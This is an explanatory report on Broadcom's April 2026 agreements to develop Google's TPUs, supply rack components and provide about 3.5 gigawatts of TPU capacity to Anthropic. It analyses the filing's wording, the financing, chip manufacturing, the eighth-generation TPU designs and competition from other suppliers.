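# Broadcom's April 2026 agreements to build Google's TPUs and supply 3.5 gigawatts of them to Anthropic

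## The three companies and their earlier TPU agreements

On 6 April 2026 Broadcom, a US company that makes chips and business software, disclosed agreements involving Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), with Google and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026), a short report that US-listed companies use to disclose events between their regular accounts, covers a long-term agreement to develop future generations of TPUs for Google, an agreement to supply Google with networking and other parts until as late as 2031, and an expanded arrangement among all three companies. This arrangement gives Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom, starting in 2027. Anthropic (2026) announced the deal the same day, gave its size only as "multiple gigawatts", and called it the company's "most significant compute commitment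 to date".

The April deals extended business that the three companies were already doing with one another, some of it for about a decade.

### What each company does

Google owns the TPU, designs its architecture and writes the software used to program it. Google uses TPUs in its own products, including Search and the Gemini models. It also rents them out through Google Cloud, its division that sells computing to other firms over the internet.

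Broadcom turns Google's TPU design into a layout that a factory can manufacture and adds its own circuits for moving data on and off the chip at high speed. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, then makes the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom also sells the switches and optical parts that connect thousands of chips to each other. It calls a chip that it develops around one customer's workloads an XPU, or custom accelerator, and the TPU is one of these. The company took in $64 billion in the fiscal year that ended on 2 November 2025, including $20 billion from AI chips and networking, up 65% from the year before, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q4 2025 Earnings*.

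Anthropic, the user of the chips, trains the Claude models and sells access to them. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic's need for chips has grown with its sales. When it announced the April deal, it put its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips, and Amazon remains its main cloud provider.

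Google also owns part of Anthropic. It invested in several funding rounds and accepted a 15% cap on its stake and no voting rights, according to the chip analysts Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) in *TPUv7*. Google's Gemini models meanwhile compete with Claude for customers.

### TPUs, racks and gigawatts

An AI model such as Claude or Gemini is, mechanically, a very large collection of numbers. Building or using one consists almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers together. The central processor of an ordinary computer can do this, but slowly, because it is designed for many kinds of task. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the same parallelism suits AI. Nvidia, which dominates the market, sells GPUs to any buyer, who can program them for scientific simulation or video as readily as for AI.

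*TPU transformation* (Gartenberg, 2024) classes the TPU, which is more specialised, as an application-specific integrated circuit, a chip with a single purpose, which here is the matrix arithmetic of AI models. Its core is a grid of small multiplying units that pass numbers to their neighbours, so the chip does not have to go back to memory for every step. In the sixth generation, each grid measures 256 units by 256, according to Patel and colleagues. A chip that does one thing can do more of it for each dollar and each watt. But it is less flexible, and because designing a chip takes years, its designers have to bet on what AI models will look like when it arrives. Norm Jouppi, one of the TPU's lead engineers, told Gartenberg that the designers chose to give up the last 10 to 20% of optimisation so that a change in the models would not make the chip obsolete within a year.

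Software is the other drawback. Google kept its best TPU programming tools to itself, and outsiders found the chip harder to use than Nvidia's. This would be a bigger problem for a smaller customer, but Patel and colleagues think it matters little to Anthropic, which employs former Google compiler engineers and can write its own low-level code.

Google developed the TPU after its engineers calculated that if hundreds of millions of people each used its speech recognition for three minutes a day, the company would have to double the number of computers in its data centres. The first TPU went into service in 2015. According to Gartenberg, Google had expected to build fewer than 10,000 but built more than 100,000. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) analysed the chip's performance. The first TPU could only run models that had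 already been trained. The second generation could also train new ones, and Google connected 256 of the chips into a single machine to do this. Google's cloud customers could rent TPUs from early 2018.

The difference between training and running a model recurs in every agreement described here. In training, chips feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measure how far its predictions miss, slightly adjust the numbers that make up the model, and repeat until it is good enough. Thousands of chips have to work as one machine, often for weeks. Running the model, also called inference or serving, uses those numbers unchanged to answer requests. A developer decides how much to spend on training and spends it before the model has earned anything, while the computing needed for serving depends on customer demand. Anthropic uses TPUs for both. Google now designs for the two jobs separately,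 and its *Our eighth generation TPUs* introduces a pair of chips, the 8t and the 8i, that together cover training and serving.

Buyers at this scale order chips in racks, which are tall cabinets that hold the chips on trays with their power supplies, cooling and cabling. The price of a rack covers much more than the processors, so dividing it by the number of chips overstates the price of a TPU. Links inside and between the racks join the chips into larger systems. The seventh-generation TPU, which Google named Ironwood, can work in a group of up to 9,216 chips, according to The Next Web's *Google is building a four-partner chip supply chain to challenge Nvidia*.

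The industry measures these purchases in gigawatts, or billions of watts of electrical power. One reason is that electricity is often the scarcest input. A data centre's grid connection limits how many chips the building can hold, and Patel and colleagues considered power, more than chips, to be Google's main bottleneck in late 2025. The other reason is that a contract may run across several generations of hardware, so a count of chips would mean something different each year. TechInformed equated 26 gigawatts with the power that 20 million US homes use, or roughly 770,000 homes per gigawatt, and cited industry estimates of about $50 billion for a gigawatt of AI computing.

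A gigawatt of newer chips can do far more computing than a gigawatt of older ones, so power is a poor measure of how much computing the buyer gets. According to Patel and colleagues, the sixth-generation TPU had twice the peak arithmetic speed of the v5p, an earlier model, and drew significantly less power.

### The agreements before April 2026

Broadcom's work for Google is the oldest of these relationships. According to the encyclopedia entry *Tensor Processing Unit*, Broadcom has had a part in every generation of the chip, so the partnership dates from about the time of the first TPU, roughly a decade before the April filing. Google made a little over 100,000 first-generation chips and planned to make millions of TPUs in 2026, as The Next Web reported.

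Anthropic first used TPUs by renting them from Google. Anthropic and Google Cloud announced a partnership in 2023, under which Anthropic trained its models on Google's infrastructure and Google offered those models to its own business customers. By mid-2024, Anthropic was among the heavy users of rented TPUs, according to Gartenberg. Broadcom supplied Google and had no direct dealings with Anthropic in this arrangement.

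That changed in 2025, though Broadcom did not name Anthropic at first. On Broadcom's September earnings call, chief executive Hock Tan told analysts that a fourth customer for custom accelerators had placed more than $10 billion of orders for AI racks. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported it as an order for custom AI chips from an unnamed buyer. The racks held Google's TPUs, but a listener could reasonably have concluded that the customer had designed a new chip, because Tan had introduced it as one of several prospects working with Broadcom "on their own AI accelerators".

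The next announcement came from Google and Anthropic on 23 October 2025. Google Cloud (2025) said that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs in a deal worth "tens of billions of dollars", with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* gives the same figures. The chip and power figures are consistent, since a gigawatt spread over a million chips allows 1,000 watts per chip, including its share of networking and cooling. Both figures are less firm than the headlines suggested, because a million is an upper limit, Anthropic wrote that it "plans" the expansion, and neither company published a minimum purchase, a price or a term of years. Bloomberg's *Google's TPU Chips Find an AI Sweet Spot Decade After Debut* (2025) still took the deal as a sign that adoption of the chip outside Google was finally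 growing.

The companies did not explain how the September order related to the October agreement. In November, Patel and colleagues estimated that Broadcom would sell 400,000 of the million chips directly to Anthropic, in finished Ironwood racks worth about $10 billion, and that Anthropic would rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud for about $42 billion. If they are right, the September order was the first phase of the October deal, and adding the two together would count the same chips twice. The purchase works out to about $25,000 per chip, including its share of the rack, and the rental to about $70,000, presumably because the rent also covers the building, the electricity and Google's margin over several years.

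Part of this estimate proved right within weeks. On Broadcom's December call, Tan named Anthropic as the buyer and confirmed that the $10 billion order was for Ironwood racks. He said Anthropic had also placed an $11 billion order for delivery in late 2026. The two orders totaled $21 billion, slightly more than Broadcom's AI revenue in the fiscal year that had just ended.

At $25,000 a chip, the $11 billion order would buy another 440,000 TPUs. With the 400,000 in the earlier order and the 600,000 rented from Google, the total would be 1.44 million, well above the one million maximum the companies announced in October. Either the second order was outside the October agreement, or Anthropic was buying more of its million chips and renting fewer than Patel and colleagues had supposed. The rental figures are an outside estimate, so there is no way to tell which.

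On Broadcom's March 2026 earnings call, Tan said that Anthropic was off to "a very good start" on 1 gigawatt of TPU computing in 2026 and that he expected its demand to exceed 3 gigawatts in 2027, according to CRN's *Broadcom CEO Explains $100B Chip Vision, Nvidia, VMware And Supply Chain Success*. Tom's Hardware takes the 2026 gigawatt to be the capacity in the October agreement. It could equally be the racks that Broadcom was selling directly, since 840,000 chips at a little over 1,000 watts each also come to nearly a gigawatt. Analysts at the bank Mizuho, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated Broadcom's AI revenue from Anthropic at $21 billion in 2026, the sum of the two known orders, and $42 billion in 2027.

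Investors who had followed the March call therefore already knew the rough size of what Broadcom would disclose in April, but not how Anthropic would pay. On 31 March, six days before the filing, an agreement took effect under which Broadcom would accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for the rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the contract on 26 October, among the exhibits to its share offering.

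## What Broadcom's April 2026 filing says and leaves open

Broadcom's Form 8-K describes the April agreements in four sentences, one for two agreements with Google and three for the arrangement with Anthropic. Broadcom attached no contracts, so outsiders had little other information, and small choices of wording matter a lot.

### The two agreements with Google

Broadcom and Google signed two agreements. Under the Long Term Agreement, Broadcom will "develop and supply" TPUs for Google's future TPU generations. Broadcom did not say how many generations the agreement covers, or whether it covers every chip in a generation. The Supply Assurance Agreement covers networking and other components for Google's next AI racks, and does not mention development work.

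The sentence's only date is in its last words, "through up to 2031", which directly follow the rack components. The natural reading is that the date applies to the Supply Assurance Agreement and that the Long Term Agreement has no stated end. The date could also grammatically cover both agreements, and several early accounts read it that way. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) applied it to both chips and components, as did South (2026), in *Broadcom's Long-Term Google TPU Deal Is Bigger Than It Looks*. Boardroom Alpha, a firm that indexes company filings, did the same in the summary above its copy of Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The trade publication Verdict applied the date only to the component agreement, which is closer to the text. All four left out the words "up to", which mean that the agreement ends in 2031 at the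 latest and could end earlier.

Broadcom's next quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), shows that the company had signed a very large chip contract, but it does not settle the matter. Broadcom reports how much revenue its customers have firmly committed to but it has not yet earned. This figure was about $45.0 billion on 1 February, before the April agreements (Broadcom, 2026), and about $164.6 billion on 3 May. The new total includes a long-term contract for custom AI accelerators that Broadcom signed during the quarter.

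Broadcom does not name the customer or give the contract's end date in its note on these commitments. Google is the most likely customer, because the timing and the type of contract both match. Tan also told analysts in June that Google had committed a "very substantial" amount of money, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). But on the same call Tan mentioned another April deal, with Meta, for several generations of Meta's own AI chip. The note could refer to that deal instead, though Meta's first order was for only one gigawatt.

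Broadcom expected to earn about 30% of the committed $164.6 billion, or some $49 billion, within 12 months. At that pace it would earn the whole sum by about the autumn of 2029, or sooner if sales speed up, as Tan expects. Broadcom's own long-term purchase commitments, mostly for inventory, have similar timing. They total $128 billion, nearly all of it for fiscal 2027 and 2028. An agreement on TPUs could still run to 2031, with smaller or less certain amounts at the end. But these accounts don't confirm that date for the chips, and the press reports that gave it were based on one ambiguous phrase.

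### The arrangement with Anthropic

Broadcom began the second paragraph, which covers Anthropic, with "Separately", and nothing in the text makes Google's commitments depend on Anthropic's. Broadcom also used looser wording for the arrangement with Anthropic. It wrote that the three companies "expanded their current strategic collaboration", whereas Broadcom and Google "entered into" two titled agreements. The difference may only be stylistic, since Anthropic (2026) announced the same day that it had signed a new agreement with Google and Broadcom.

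Broadcom described the approximately 3.5 gigawatts as part of the "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPU capacity that Anthropic committed to. Anthropic presumably gets the rest by another route, most likely Google Cloud, because it presented the deal as an extension of its work with both Google Cloud and Broadcom. Neither Broadcom nor Anthropic published the total or how much comes through each route.

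Broadcom gave 2027 as the starting year but did not give a schedule. Delivering all 3.5 gigawatts in 2027 would fit the text, and so would a gradual build-up over several years. Tan's March forecast of Anthropic's demand suggests a fast start, but Broadcom did not repeat it in the filing.

Anthropic will "access" this capacity "through Broadcom", which leaves unclear who will own the chips. Under the 2025 orders, Broadcom sold Anthropic finished racks. In June, a Barclays analyst asked Tan about the new deal, assuming that Broadcom's chips were serving as a guarantee for it. According to MarketBeat, Tan corrected him and said that Broadcom itself was providing the computing capacity. Minutes earlier, however, Tan and his finance chief had insisted that Broadcom sold only chips, not racks. The two answers are consistent if another party buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom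 was recruiting investors to do that at the time.

The third sentence of the filing is the most important for judging how firm the deal is. Broadcom wrote that Anthropic's consumption of the expanded capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Broadcom did not define success, give a revenue target or test date, or indicate who would decide whether Anthropic had met the condition.

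The sentence may describe the contract: if Anthropic's sales disappoint, it can take less capacity, so 3.5 gigawatts is closer to a target than an order. It could also be a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that a young company has made a promise it can keep only if it continues to grow. The word "consumption" fits both readings, because a customer can owe rent on computers it isn't using.

Broadcom's report for the quarter to 3 May supports the second reading for at least part of the capacity. It describes a customer, unnamed but almost certainly Anthropic, with lease obligations over five-year terms, and lists what Broadcom can do if the customer defaults. A customer that could take less capacity when business was poor would have little to default on. On that reading, the clause would describe a risk that Anthropic cannot pay, and Broadcom and the lenders would bear the cost along with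 Anthropic.

Broadcom disclosed in the last of the four sentences that the companies were still in talks with "certain operational and financial partners". Operational partners would presumably house and run the machines, and financial partners would help pay for them. The companies had therefore announced 3.5 gigawatts before settling all of the buildings or the money. Broadcom did not mention its own part in the financing, the loan agreement of 31 March. The loan became widely known only with Anthropic's share offering, when Dina (2026) reported it in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. A shareholder reading the filing in April could easily have assumed that all the financing would come from others.

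On the June call, Tan gave a higher figure than 3.5 gigawatts without explaining the difference. He said that the April agreement would give Anthropic access to "another five gigawatts" from 2027, on top of more than one gigawatt in 2026. He may have been counting Anthropic's whole commitment, including capacity that it does not get through Broadcom, or the companies may have enlarged the deal after 6 April. The first explanation fits the filing's reference to a larger total, but Tan described the five gigawatts as capacity Broadcom had agreed to provide.

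### What Broadcom left out

Broadcom did not disclose a price for any of the three deals or the number of chips or racks. It did not say whether Google may use other TPU suppliers, or whether Google or Anthropic must buy a minimum amount. It named no data centre, builder or TPU generation, and gave no end date for Anthropic's access. Without a price and a schedule, investors could only guess at the revenue from 3.5 gigawatts, and analysts' estimates have varied as a result.

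Broadcom could be this brief because it used Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, a form with numbered items for different kinds of event. The guide accompanying Boardroom Alpha's copy of the filing lists Item 1.01 for entering a material agreement and Item 8.01 for "other events". Under Item 1.01, a company must report an important binding contract made outside the ordinary course of its business and summarise the main terms. Item 8.01 is optional. Companies use it for news that they think shareholders will want and that no other item requires them to report, and they decide how much detail to give.

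Broadcom probably reported the two Google agreements under Item 8.01 because designing and selling chips is its ordinary business, and a contract to do so generally counts as ordinary even when it is very large. Their placement there does not mean that the agreements are minor or not binding. The Anthropic arrangement may be under Item 8.01 for the same reason, or because some of the contracts were not yet final while talks with partners continued, but the heading alone is not enough to tell which reason applied.

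In its usual caution about forward-looking statements, Broadcom warned that actual results could differ materially from its expectations and said it had no duty to update those statements unless the law required it. The 3.5-gigawatt estimate could therefore go out of date without a corrected filing.

### Anthropic's announcement and the first reactions

Anthropic's announcement of 6 April is vaguer about the deal than Broadcom's filing. Anthropic said it expected the capacity to come online from 2027, and it mentioned neither the condition of commercial success nor the search for financial partners. Unlike Broadcom, it said where the computers would go, with the "vast majority" in the United States. It called this a major expansion of its November 2025 promise to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, but named no states or sites.

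Most of the other new information concerned Anthropic's sales, which bear directly on the condition in Broadcom's filing. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had more than tripled in a little over three months, to more than $30 billion. The number of business customers spending at a rate of over $1 million a year had risen from just over 500 in February to more than 1,000. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, described the deal as a response to this growth and part of a "disciplined approach" to adding capacity.

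These figures show that Anthropic was commercially successful by any reasonable test in April 2026. They are weaker evidence of how it will be doing when it has to pay for the chips. The capacity would only begin to arrive in 2027, run-rate revenue can fall as quickly as it rises, and Anthropic published no profit figure or forecast with its revenue figure.

Broadcom's shares rose about 3% in extended trading on the evening of the filing, according to Reuters, and were up 3.65% the next morning, according to South. South argued that agreements this long let investors forecast Broadcom's revenue much further ahead than is normal for a chip company. The modest rise makes sense because Tan had already discussed Anthropic's demand in March. The length of the commitment to Google was probably the bigger surprise.

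Analysts' doubts also concerned Google more than Anthropic. On the June call, Blayne Curtis of the investment bank Jefferies told Tan that there was "a lot of concern about share within that customer", meaning that Google might give more of its TPU work to Broadcom's competitors. He asked whether the Long Term Agreement guaranteed Broadcom a fixed amount or a share of the business. Tan answered that Google had committed to a large sum of money. He said he would like to win every TPU design but expected "some diversity of sources" because Google's need for computing was growing so fast. His answer implies that the agreement guarantees Broadcom a certain amount of Google's spending, which he did not disclose, but is not exclusive, so Broadcom's share of the TPU programme may still shrink.

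## How a TPU is made and what Google's agreements with Broadcom secure

By Broadcom's June call, Google also had the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek working on the TPU. The value of the April agreements to Google and Broadcom depends on how much of Broadcom's work another supplier could do and on which materials and factory capacity are scarce.

### From Google's design to a finished chip

Google starts work on each TPU generation years before anyone can use it. It decided "several years ago" to split the eighth generation into a training chip and a serving chip, because it expected demand for serving to grow. Its engineers worked with Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, and based some specifications directly on the models. For example, they sized the memory on the 8i chip itself to fit a reasoning model's KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save a model from reprocessing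 a whole conversation for each new word.

Google also writes the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions for a particular chip. Code written for Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU, therefore also runs on the eighth, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

Broadcom's layout of the chip specifies where the factory should put each of billions of transistors and wires. Tom's Hardware reported in April that Broadcom also supplies the power management, the packaging and the high-speed input-output circuits, known as SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser). A SerDes combines many slower signals from inside the chip into one very fast stream, which is separated again at the other end. These circuits are hard to design because fast electrical signals weaken and blur over even short wires. A TPU needs many of them, since each 8i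 can exchange 19.2 terabits per second with other chips.

The finished layout goes to TSMC, a step engineers call tape-out. Mistakes found afterwards are expensive to fix, because the factory has to make new patterns and process new silicon. TSMC makes both eighth-generation chips on its N3 family of manufacturing processes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy*.

Broadcom agreed to "develop and supply" the chips, so it is paid for finished hardware as well as engineering. It pays TSMC to make them and adds its own margin. That margin is lower than on Broadcom's other products, and the growth of custom accelerators reduced the company's overall margin in the quarter to 2 August, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom's $128 billion of purchase commitments presumably include a great deal of TSMC's output.

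The processor then needs memory. TPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which specialist manufacturers such as SK hynix make by stacking memory chips. The stacks have to sit right beside the processor because an ordinary circuit board cannot hold enough wires between the two. TSMC's method of joining them, called CoWoS, places the processor and memory stacks on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring.

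This packaging step is one of the main bottlenecks. James (2026) reported in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* that TSMC's CoWoS lines were fully booked until the end of 2027. James considered Intel's method, EMIB, the only credible alternative. It uses small silicon bridges where chips meet instead of a full layer beneath them. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than three million TPUs this way, but not until 2028, a year after Anthropic's new capacity starts to arrive.

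The package sits on a substrate, a layer that connects it to the circuit board. Substrates are scarce too, and Tan told analysts in September that a Broadcom facility in Singapore should ease the shortage somewhat in fiscal 2027.

Memory is a bigger problem, and Broadcom can do little about it. A Google Cloud supply-chain director put high-performance memory at more than 75% of an AI server's hardware cost, according to *Google's TPUs and Software Tackle 75% AI Memory Costs* (Hart, 2026). That figure is surprisingly high and may reflect the 2026 memory shortage as much as the servers' design. If it is even roughly right, memory makers get more of Google's money than Broadcom and TSMC do.

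Broadcom does not supply memory to its customers, and Tan warned that the shortage could delay their use of its chips. A guaranteed supply of TPUs therefore does not ensure that customers will have working computers. Google may have partly allowed for the shortage in its design. According to an analysis by the trade publication Next Platform, cited by Tom's Hardware, Google ran the memory on the 8t training chip more slowly to get more usable parts and lower the cost of each chip.

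### Racks, pods and the network

Each tray in an 8i rack holds four chips. Ordinary processors, called hosts, prepare data and pass it to the TPUs. In the 8t and 8i systems, the hosts are Google's Axion processors, based on designs from the British company Arm. Liquid cooling removes the heat.

Google joins many trays into a pod, a group of chips with direct links to each other. The links in an Ironwood or 8t pod form a three-dimensional grid in which the end of each row connects back to its start, a shape called a torus. This works well for training, when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but a message to a distant chip has to pass through many others. In a grid of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the farthest chip is half a ring away in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps.

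These delays matter more in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to the specialised parts of the model that suit it, because those parts may be on any chip in the pod. For the 8i, Google therefore replaced the torus with a layout called Boardfly. Copper cables link eight trays into a group of 32 chips, and optical switches connect 36 of these groups. The groups hold 1,152 chips in total, of which 1,024 are active and the other 128 are presumably spares. A message between any two active chips takes at most seven steps.

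The optical switches redirect beams of light, so Google can route around a broken part without sending a technician to move cables. Google aims for 8t systems to spend more than 97% of their time on useful training work. Another network, Virgo, can connect more than 134,000 of the 8t chips.

In the Supply Assurance Agreement, Broadcom promised Google a supply of network parts. Broadcom did not list the components, but it makes switch chips, lasers and the processors that clean up signals on optical links. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its chip business, said in September that Broadcom had enlarged several of its laser factories during 2026 and would expand them significantly over the next two years. The agreement makes sense because a missing laser can leave a rack of finished processors idle.

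### Ironwood, the 8t and the 8i

In 2026, Broadcom was delivering the Ironwood generation of TPUs in volume to Google and Anthropic. The 8t and 8i are Ironwood's successors. Google intends the 8t mainly for pre-training, the long first stage of training. The 8i is for serving and post-training, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

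| | Ironwood | 8t | 8i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Training and serving | Pre-training | Serving and post-training |
| Peak speed per chip (petaflops) | 4.6 (8-bit) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 10.1 (4-bit) |
| High-bandwidth memory | 192 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of that memory | about 7,400 GB/s | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| Memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Chips in the largest pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1,024 active |
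| Peak speed per pod (exaflops) | 42.5 | 121 | about 10 |

A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. The eighth-generation figures come from Gupta and Mugazambi, except for the two pod speeds. The 8t pod's speed comes from Google's announcement of the two chips, and the 8i pod's speed is the speed of one chip multiplied by 1,024. The Ironwood pod figures come from Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, and the single-chip Ironwood figures follow from those and from comparisons that Google and Tom's Hardware make with the newer chips.

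Google describes an 8t pod as nearly three times as fast as an Ironwood pod, but it is comparing the 8t's speed with 4-bit numbers to Ironwood's speed with 8-bit numbers. Using 4-bit numbers doubles the speed of the 8t's main arithmetic units, so at the same precision an 8t pod is closer to 1.4 times as fast. Developers can use 4-bit numbers for some of their work without making the model noticeably worse, so the real improvement for a given customer lies between the two figures.

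The 8i's improvements are mostly in memory. To produce each new word, a model has to read a large part of its stored numbers, so the chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The 8i has 50% more high-bandwidth memory than Ironwood and three times as much memory on the chip itself. Google says the 8i does up to 80% more work per dollar than Ironwood when answers must come quickly, and the 8t does up to 2.7 times as much large-scale training per dollar. It says both chips do up to twice as much work per watt. These are the manufacturer's own comparisons, and they are maximums, so many customers will get less.

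Broadcom plans to supply Anthropic with the 8i in 2027, according to CRN. If so, the capacity announced in April is best suited to serving Claude and to reinforcement learning. Both chips can train and serve models, so Anthropic could still train new models on the 8i, though less efficiently than on the 8t.

In November, Google added two more systems to the generation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, the 8i Max combines two 8i chips in one package, and the 8tx pairs the 8t chip with AMD host processors, mainly for customers with confidential data. Google's cloud page still lists all four systems as "coming soon", although Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i to Google by early August. Google can use chips in its own data centres well before it rents them to customers.

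### MediaTek and Google's other chip partners

Press reports and Tan disagree about who turned which eighth-generation design into a chip. When Google introduced the two chips in April, Tom's Hardware wrote that MediaTek was "understood to be" handling the 8i and Broadcom the 8t. In September, Tan told analysts that Broadcom had begun production shipments of the 8i for Google. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* quotes the same statement.

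Tan's account is better evidence because he was describing his own company's shipments to its shareholders, while Tom's Hardware did not name a source. The 8i is therefore at least mostly Broadcom's. According to the transcript in StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, Tan also said Broadcom was shipping the 8i ahead of MediaTek, so MediaTek evidently has its own chip to deliver. By elimination, that would be the 8t and 8tx, but Google has not confirmed this. Alternatively, the two companies may have worked on different parts of one package, since the 8i contains several separate pieces of silicon.

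Sources also disagree about Ironwood. Peddie (2026) reports in *MediaTek’s AI bets diverge across markets* that MediaTek designs Ironwood's SerDes die, the piece of silicon that handles communication, and licenses the design to Google. Tom's Hardware lists SerDes among Broadcom's contributions to the TPU. Peddie does not explain the difference, and relying on his account alone would be risky. If he is right, MediaTek was already doing some of Broadcom's most specialised work a generation before the reported split.

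MediaTek's custom-chip sales are still small next to Broadcom's AI sales. *MediaTek eyes high-single-digit revenue growth, 20% ASIC share by 2027* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, expected $2 billion of revenue from custom chips in 2026, and Peddie gives a later target of $2.5 billion. Broadcom expected about $58 billion from AI chips and networking in fiscal 2026. MediaTek's low total suggests that its TPU would reach volume production only late in 2026 or afterwards, which fits Tan's remark.

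Tsai's plans for 2027 are much larger. Liu reported in August that Tsai was aiming for 15 to 20% of an $80 billion market, or $12 billion to $16 billion. Peddie puts the target at 10 to 15%, which would be $8 billion to $12 billion. The dollar amounts are more useful than the percentages because Broadcom's custom accelerators alone could bring in more than $80 billion. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, and custom accelerators would account for about $84 billion of that if they keep their recent share of 73%.

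MediaTek is also working on a ninth-generation chip, code-named Triggerfish, that combines a host processor and the TPU's computing silicon in a single package, according to Mujtaba's *Google Taps MediaTek to Build TPUv9 "Triggerfish"* (2026). Design revisions have delayed a ninth-generation project involving MediaTek. EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026), which relays a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times, puts the first tape-out in January 2027 and the first shipments about a year later.

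Google has given smaller jobs to other companies. Marvell, a US competitor of Broadcom, is designing a TPU networking chip that Intel will manufacture, according to *Marvell Scores Another Win After NVIDIA CEO's Trillion-Dollar Praise* (Saleem, 2026). Hart reports another agreement with Marvell, on chips that control storage. The tenth-generation TPU will have several vendors, according to *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu, 2026), though Google has not published a list. These accounts come largely from the supply chain and describe plans that Google can still change.

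### What Google and Broadcom each gain and give up

Google gets a supplier that has already delivered seven generations of the TPU. Broadcom's engineers can reuse circuits that work and start on the next TPU while the factory is still making the current one. Tan said in September that Broadcom had "consistently" been the fastest at taking a TPU from definition to production. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Ironwood's volumes, the timing of the 8i and MediaTek's reported delay support the claim.

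This speed is worth a lot to Google. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, said that servers with Google's own chips pay back their cost in less than a year (Liu, 2026, *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*). At that rate, each month of delay costs Google at least a twelfth of the server's price in lost earnings.

A cheaper supplier can easily cost more overall if it delivers late. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, estimated that using two suppliers could cut the cost per chip by up to 30% compared with buying only from Broadcom. If memory makes up three-quarters of a server's hardware cost and the saving applies only to the rest, Google would save less than 8% of the total. A month's delay would cancel that saving. This rough calculation assumes that customers are waiting for the capacity, but it explains why Google would sign a long agreement with its more expensive supplier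 while also developing a cheaper one.

In return, Google has committed a large sum before knowing exactly what it will need. If AI models change so much that TPUs suit them badly, or if demand for computing falls, Google may have to pay for chips it no longer wants.

Broadcom gets several years' notice of its largest projects. By June it could see AI demand into 2028 and had taken more than $30 billion in AI orders, according to MarketBeat. That information lets it reserve manufacturing capacity and build factories with much less risk. Broadcom expected to spend $1.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter ending in early November, up from $532 million the quarter before, partly to add capacity.

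Broadcom also gave up its position as Google's only partner on the TPU, which it had held from 2015 until MediaTek joined, and it accepts lower margins than it earns elsewhere. It has promised to buy inventory worth far more than its annual sales. Google's commitments cover part of that risk, but the public documents do not show how much. Broadcom's TPU sales to Anthropic also depend on Google, which owns the design and presumably has to approve sales to other companies.

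### How far Google is locked in

Google could not replace Broadcom for the next two years or so. A new supplier would need to lay out the chip, test it and find packaging capacity, which TSMC has already sold to others. On the reported schedule, MediaTek's ninth-generation chip will take about a year to get from first tape-out to shipment, after the design work is done. MediaTek does have some packaging capacity. Tom's Hardware cites a report by the research firm TrendForce that MediaTek initially booked 20,000 CoWoS wafers for the TPU programme and might raise this to 150,000 by 2027.

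MediaTek depends on many of the same suppliers as Broadcom. Both need TSMC to make the silicon, and Google needs scarce memory whichever company lays out the chip. A second design company gives Google a better price and some protection against one company's mistakes, but it helps little if TSMC runs short of capacity. Intel's packaging would help more with such a shortage, starting in 2028.

The network agreement strengthens Broadcom's position. Converge Digest's *Broadcom Secures Long-Term Role in Google’s TPU Roadmap* (2026) argues that working on both the chip and the network places Broadcom inside Google's "core design loop". Knowing what the next switch can do helps an engineer design the chip that connects to it. But Google has reportedly assigned a networking chip to Marvell, so Broadcom does not have the networking work to itself either.

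Over a longer period, the case that Google is locked in to Broadcom is weak. Customers usually get stuck with a chip supplier because their software runs only on its chips, but Google owns both the TPU's architecture and the compiler. It can give the next chip's layout to MediaTek without asking Gemini's engineers or Anthropic to rewrite their programs. If MediaTek did produce the 8t, Google has already done this within a single generation.

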